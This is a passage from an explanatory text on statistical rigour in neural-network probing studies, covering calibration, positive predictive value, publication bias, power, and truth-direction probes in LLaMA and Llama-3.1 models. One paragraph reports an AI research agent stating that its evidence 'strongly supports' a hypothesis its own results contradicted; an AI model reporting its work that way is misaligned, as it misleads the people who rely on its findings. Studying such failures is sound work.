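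Before opening the test set, the researcher should calibrate step 7, which depends most on assumptions. To do this, they keep the real activations, draw tags from a different, more flexible model of the word and its neighbours, and run the procedure, including the choice of layer, 1,000 times. The null hypothesis is true in these data, but the model in step 7 is slightly wrong, as it will be for real text. If the procedure rejects the null hypothesis in more than about 6.4% of runs, the model in step 7 needs improvement. Further runs, in which one direction in the activations also influences the tags, show how large an effect must be for the procedure to detect it 80% of the time.

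The probe could still succeed by distinguishing things from actions instead of nouns from verbs. The researcher can check this by reporting separate results for words such as "visit" and "attack", whose noun and verb uses both describe an action. If the probe works for "book" but not for these words, it has probably learned a difference in meaning rather than in part of speech.

Suppose the calibration shows that the procedure usually detects a 2-point advantage over the neighbouring words. If the probe then scores 90% on the real tags and about 90% on the tags redrawn in step 7, the result counts against the claim, even though 90% is far above chance. The layer would still carry information about word class, but probably little beyond what the word and its two neighbours provide. If the 99 random networks also average 90%, the researcher can no longer claim that the layers learned this information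 in training.

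## What do false positives do to the published record, and what does preventing them cost?

Readers of the literature need to know what share of its positive claims are true. That share depends on the tests' error rate, which calibration measures, but also on how many of the tested hypotheses were true and how often the tests detected the true ones.

### From the error rate to the share of true claims

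Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out this share, the positive predictive value (PPV), for medical research. To apply the calculation to probing, suppose that researchers test 1,000 hypotheses of the form "this layer encodes this feature" and that 200 of them are true. With a power of 80%, the researchers confirm 160 of the true hypotheses. With an error rate of 5%, they also confirm 40 of the 800 false ones, so 160 of their 200 positive claims, or 80%, are true. In general,

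PPV = π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α]

where π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true (the prior), 1 − β is the power and α is the real error rate. If researchers treat 1,000 tokens of 50 words as independent, α can be 45% instead of the nominal 5%, as calculated earlier. They then confirm 360 of the false hypotheses, and only 160 of 520 positive claims, or 31%, are true.

Nobody knows π, the prior probability that a claim is true, for probing studies. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objected that we can't know such probabilities in medicine either. The objection is at least as strong for probing, because no independent record exists of which features networks encode. The prior also depends on the null hypothesis. It is close to 1 for the claim that a layer and a feature of the text are not independent, and probably very low for the claim that one particular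 neuron encodes part of speech.

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, put the calculation in a form that separates the unknown part from the rest:

odds after a positive result = prior odds × (power / error rate)

At 80% power, a significant result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16 if the Type I error rate is 5%, but only by about 1.8 if it is 45%. The table shows the resulting share of true claims for several priors.

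| Share of tested hypotheses that are true | PPV at a 5% error rate | PPV at a 45% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 2% |
| 5% | 46% | 9% |
| 20% | 80% | 31% |
| 50% | 94% | 64% |
| 80% | 98% | 88% |

Any estimate of the percentage of published probing claims that are false therefore assumes a prior. But researchers can estimate the multiplier without knowing the prior, because calibration measures both the error rate and the power. Calibration deliberately creates the kind of field that Ioannidis imagines, in which there is nothing to discover and the effects researchers report measure only their own bias.

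The error rate in the formula has to be the false positive rate for the claim being made. Suppose the claim is that training taught BERT about part of speech, but the test only checks whether the probe beats chance. Probes on untrained networks also beat chance, so with enough data the false positive rate for this claim approaches 100%. The multiplier is then about 1, so a significant result barely changes the odds that the claim is true.

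### Selective publication

Ioannidis uses u for the share of negative results that researchers still report as positive, for example because they tried several analyses and kept the best one. He names artificial intelligence methods as one of the fields where this is likely. If u is 10% in the first example, researchers claim 4 more true hypotheses and 76 more false ones, and the PPV falls from 80% to 59%.

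More data can't fully fix this. As α and β approach zero, the PPV approaches R / (R + u), where R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses. Here R is 0.25, so the PPV would be only 71% even with perfect tests.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, called the argument partly circular because the model gives even strong studies little weight as evidence. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply with the same main title, answered that his formulas accept any p-value and that bias limits the PPV however strong the data are. Both points apply to probing. A valid p-value of 0.0001 is much stronger evidence than the multiplier of 16 implies, but the limit on the PPV depends on the bias term u, which nobody has measured for probing either.

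Selection can also happen when every analysis is honest and careful. Suppose five teams independently test each of the 1,000 hypotheses at an actual error rate of 5%, and publish only positive results. Nearly all of the 200 true hypotheses and about 181 of the 800 false ones will get at least one published confirmation, so only 52% of the hypotheses with a published confirmation are true. At an error rate of 45%, the figure is 21%, barely above the prior of 20%.

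If teams publish all their positive results but only a share ρ of the negative ones, published confirmations of a false hypothesis will outnumber published refutations, on average, when

ρ < α / (1 − α)

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) models how a scientific community comes to accept a claim as it sees published results. In this model, true claims almost always became accepted facts. False claims could too, with a probability that depended on the error rates, researchers' initial beliefs and how many negative results they published. Suppose every positive result is published. At a false positive rate of 5%, published results on a false claim are mostly positive only if fewer than about 5% of the negative results are published. At a rate of 45%, they are mostly positive unless researchers publish at least 82% of the negative results.

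*Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) shows that replication raises the share of claims that are true. If two independent studies confirm a hypothesis, the multiplier applies twice. With a prior of 20%, the PPV rises from 80% to over 98% at a 5% error rate, but only from 31% to 44% at a 45% error rate. If the original result came from a confound and the second study uses data with the same confound, the second success adds almost no evidence.

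### How often researchers report uncertainty

No survey seems to have counted how many probing papers report significance tests. The nearest recent evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads a project's report, runs its code and works through a checklist. They applied it to 30 projects, 20 produced by an AI research agent and ten by human researchers.

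The most common failure among the checks of a project's internal consistency was reporting key results without error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests, or without clearly explaining what variation they captured. All 20 AI-generated projects and four of the ten human ones failed this check, or 80% overall. The next most common failures, at 23% each, were writing code that departed from the plan and not giving enough justification for choices or conclusions.

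The human projects were not a random sample, and few of the 30 projects were mainly probing studies. Even with random sampling, four failures out of ten would be compatible with a true failure rate from 12% to 74%. The result for the AI-generated projects is clearer, though all of them came from one research agent. In one, the agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit it had found retained −4.2% of the original performance. As AI agents write more research, reviewers may need to check first for conclusions that contradict the reported results, since this requires no statistical test.

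*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) is an older survey of language-processing research in general. It covers 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers on GLUE, a set of language benchmarks. Most of those papers reported no significance test on the test data. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate power, and that about 51% would have been significant if tested.

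### Can probes read truth from activations?

The truth probes from the first section show how a false claim of encoding can enter the literature and how much work it takes to correct. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published such probes in 2023. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then repeated the experiment on LLaMA, a Meta model with 30 billion parameters. According to *Representation in large language models*, their probes classified between 72.2% and 97.3% of the original statements correctly, but some scored below chance on the negated ones.

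Scores below chance help show what a probe detects. A probe that detects only whether a city and country match will classify "the city of Paris is not in Australia" as false, although the statement is true. Such a probe can classify almost all simple statements correctly and still get almost all negated ones wrong.

In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed a model that explains both results. Let τ be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The activations for a statement are then roughly

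average + τ × t_G + τp × t_P

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction that reverses under negation. The simplest probe for affirmative statements uses the difference between the average activations of true and false ones, which points along t_G + t_P. In negated statements, truth instead moves the activations along t_G − t_P. The probe's signal there is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

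so the probe works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, and gives reversed answers if it is shorter.

Whether t_G or t_P is longer depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes on each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, a probe for simple statements about cities had an AUROC close to 1, but in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers t_G dominated, and probes for simple statements also worked on negated ones.

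A researcher who probed only layer 7 with simple statements could have made a false claim even with a valid permutation test, grouped splits and a correction for multiple tests.

But the failure on negated statements doesn't prove that a network lacks a truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and suggests that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. It tested this on six topics with Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Poulis and colleagues report that the study found strong generalisation across simple logical changes and weaker generalisation to question-answering benchmarks. However, it counted a probe as successful on a topic if its AUROC on negated statements was above 0.5, a threshold that a probe that only guesses would pass on about half the topics.

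*Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning. It measures separation with d′, the distance between the average scores of true and false statements in standard deviations. A negative d′ means that false statements score higher on average. In two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes for simple statements had a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43 on negated ones. After fine-tuning on example answers, the values were +0.69 and +3.05. In the base models too, other probes could tell whether each negated statement was true, so the information was present, but the probes for simple statements had found a different direction.

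Another check is to measure how much of a probe's success the wording of statements could explain. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023 with a classifier that uses only words and short phrases. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another scored 0.97 on Spanish-English translations, where the wording-only classifier scored 0.49 and chance is 0.5. This is good evidence that the probes detect something beyond wording. But when transferred between "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, the probes scored only 0.07 for a model with 13 billion parameters and 0.55 for one with 70 billion.

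Researchers have since made probes that work on both affirmative and negated statements. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a direction from layer 49 of Qwen3-32B that perfectly separated true from false statements of each kind. On 200 other statements, its median AUC across 15 models was 0.96. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it identified only half of the positive items.

The current evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one, that in the middle layers of several models, a direction distinguishes true from false statements about simple facts, including negated statements. Poulis and colleagues found that such directions are much less general for arithmetic and for statements that require counting, where they appear in later layers and transfer less well between tasks. Finding such a direction does not show that a model uses it to produce answers.

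### The cost in sample size

Careful tests need more data. Zhu and colleagues trained probes on multilingual BERT and GloVe to tell whether a sentence is in the past or present tense. They repeatedly drew test sets from their data, applied McNemar's test to the two probes' answers, and counted how often the difference was significant. This rate, the test's power, was below 0.8 with 1,024 test sentences but sufficient with 4,096. When the task was to detect swapped words, 256 sentences were enough to distinguish BERT from a version damaged by training on scrambled text. Their accuracies differed by about 13 points.

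The figures for BERT and GloVe are only a rough guide. The average difference in accuracy was 3.6 points with 1,024 test sentences, 0.9 with 4,096 and 3.2 with 16,384. Zhu and colleagues attribute this instability to some badly trained probes.

For McNemar's test at the two-sided 5% level, the number of independent items needed for 80% power is approximately

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

where δ is the true difference in accuracy and d is the share of items on which exactly one probe is right. In the earlier comparison of BERT's layers 6 and 12, δ was 0.009 and d was 0.041, so a researcher would need about 4,000 words. If the words came in groups with a design effect of 6.7, about 27,000 would be necessary.

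Correcting for multiple tests requires more data, but the amount needed grows much more slowly than the number of tests. Keeping 80% power after a Bonferroni correction takes about 1.8 times as much data as a single test for 13 layers, and about 3.7 times as much for 9,984 neurons. But if the researcher can't collect more data, power falls from 80% to 46% for the layers and to about 4% for the neurons.

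Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula for the size of the training set. It uses a theorem that limits the difference in accuracy between the probe that training finds and the best possible probe of the same type. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the chance that the limit fails, the difference is at most

√(2 ln(2|F| / δ) / n)

where n is the number of training examples and |F| is the number of possible probes. A linear probe on D activations has D + 1 weights, each stored as a 32-bit number. The paper counts 2³² × (D + 1) possible probes, but every weight can take any of 2³² values independently of the others, so the correct number is 2^(32(D + 1)).

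With D = 4,096, n = 65,536 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the paper's count gives a limit of 0.039. The correct count gives 1.67, which is uninformative because two accuracies can never differ by more than 1. For BERT's 768 activations, the limit is 0.72, still larger than the difference between guessing and perfect accuracy on a two-class task. Lowering it to 0.05 would take nearly 14 million examples. The theorem covers the worst case, so real probes can learn from far fewer. The paper's recommended training sizes therefore have no theoretical guarantee, but the error doesn't affect the power estimates for 1,024 and 4,096 test sentences, which came from resampling real results.

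### Exaggerated effects in small studies

Low power hides real effects, and Card and colleagues explain that it also tends to exaggerate the effects that reach significance, because in a small study only an unusually high score can pass the threshold. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 55% and chance is 50%. With 100 independent words, the probe needs at least 59 correct answers for a significant result in a one-sided test, which happens only 24% of the time. The average score in those cases is 61.4%, so the probe's advantage over chance appears more than twice as large as it is. With 1,000 words, the power is 93% and the average significant score is 55.2%.

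The exaggeration can also make a replication too small. A second team that believes the 61.4% would calculate that 117 words give 80% power, but at the true accuracy of 55% they would need about 620. With 117 words, the power would be about 28%, so the replication would fail roughly seven times in ten. Readers could easily mistake that failure for evidence that the original effect was a false positive.

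Card and colleagues found that some widely used benchmarks have test sets too small to reliably detect typical improvements between models. MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, has 1,725 test items. They estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 1.62 points for the comparison to have 80% power. Papers had claimed an average improvement of 0.63 points on this task.

Low power also reduces the PPV. With 20% power, a 20% prior and an actual Type I error rate of 5%, only half of the positive claims are true.

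### Effect sizes and Bayesian methods

Some researchers would replace significance tests with effect sizes and confidence intervals, partly because effects rarely divide into zero and non-zero. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) discusses criticism of Ioannidis's model, in which every hypothesis is either true or false. The argument is strong for probing because a representation and a feature of the text are almost never exactly independent. A reader learns more from an interval of 0.4 to 0.6 points above a random network's accuracy than from a p-value of 0.0001.

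Confidence intervals depend on the same assumptions as tests. If the test with 50 word types has an error rate of 45%, its 95% interval misses the true accuracy about 45% of the time. An interval also doesn't show whether a confound produced the effect. Researchers should report the size of the difference from a suitable baseline, with an interval that accounts for dependence. They can then test whether the difference exceeds a minimum they chose in advance.

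Bayesian methods combine a prior with the data to calculate how probable a hypothesis is, which is usually what readers want to know. Researchers who disagree about the prior can each use their own, but the calculation still needs a correct model of the data. Suppose a probe gets 550 of 1,000 tokens right, and we compare the hypothesis that it is guessing with the hypothesis that its accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. If the tokens are independent, the data favour the second hypothesis by about 12 to 1. But if the tokens carry only as much information as 149 independent observations, the data favour guessing by about 2.6 to 1. A Bayesian analysis that ignored the dependence would be as misleading as an ordinary test that ignored it.

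### Tolerating errors in exploration

In exploratory work, strict error control can discard neurons that do encode a feature. Suppose 20 of 1,000 neurons encode it. A screen with 80% power and a 5% error rate selects 16 of them along with 49 others, so three quarters of the selected neurons are false positives. If the researcher tests these 65 again on new data with the same power and error rate, about 13 true positives and two or three false positives remain, which raises the share of true positives from 25% to 84%.

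This is a good reason to accept errors in the first stage if the second stage takes place and the error rate really is 5%. If the error rate were 45% in both stages, about 198 false positives would survive and the PPV would be 6%. Testing on new data from the same source also won't remove neurons that respond to a confound. The practice is harmful mainly when researchers publish the first list as a finding.

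### When a missed feature is the worse error

The best balance between false positives and misses depends on how much harm each does. If a one-sided test has 80% power at the 5% level, raising the level to 20% increases its power to 95%. When 200 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, this change prevents 30 misses and adds 120 false positives, so it is worthwhile if a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false positive. That could be the case when a probe screens for signs of dangerous behaviour and a person can check each alarm with little effort.

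Misses are also worse when researchers want to show that something is absent. They may have tried to remove a person's gender or some hazardous knowledge from a network, and then use a probe to check that it has gone. A score that isn't significantly above chance looks reassuring, but a small test set or a weak probe would produce it too. (Bai and colleagues' agent found that the public code for one method of erasing knowledge lacked the scripts for its probing experiments, so others couldn't readily repeat that check.)

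In such cases the researcher should make the null hypothesis that the probe's accuracy is at least, say, 52%, and claim that the feature is absent only after rejecting it. If the true accuracy is 50%, a test with 80% power at the 5% level needs about 3,900 independent words. The conclusion still covers only the probes that the researcher tried. In the base models, for example, the negated statements were readable but overlooked.
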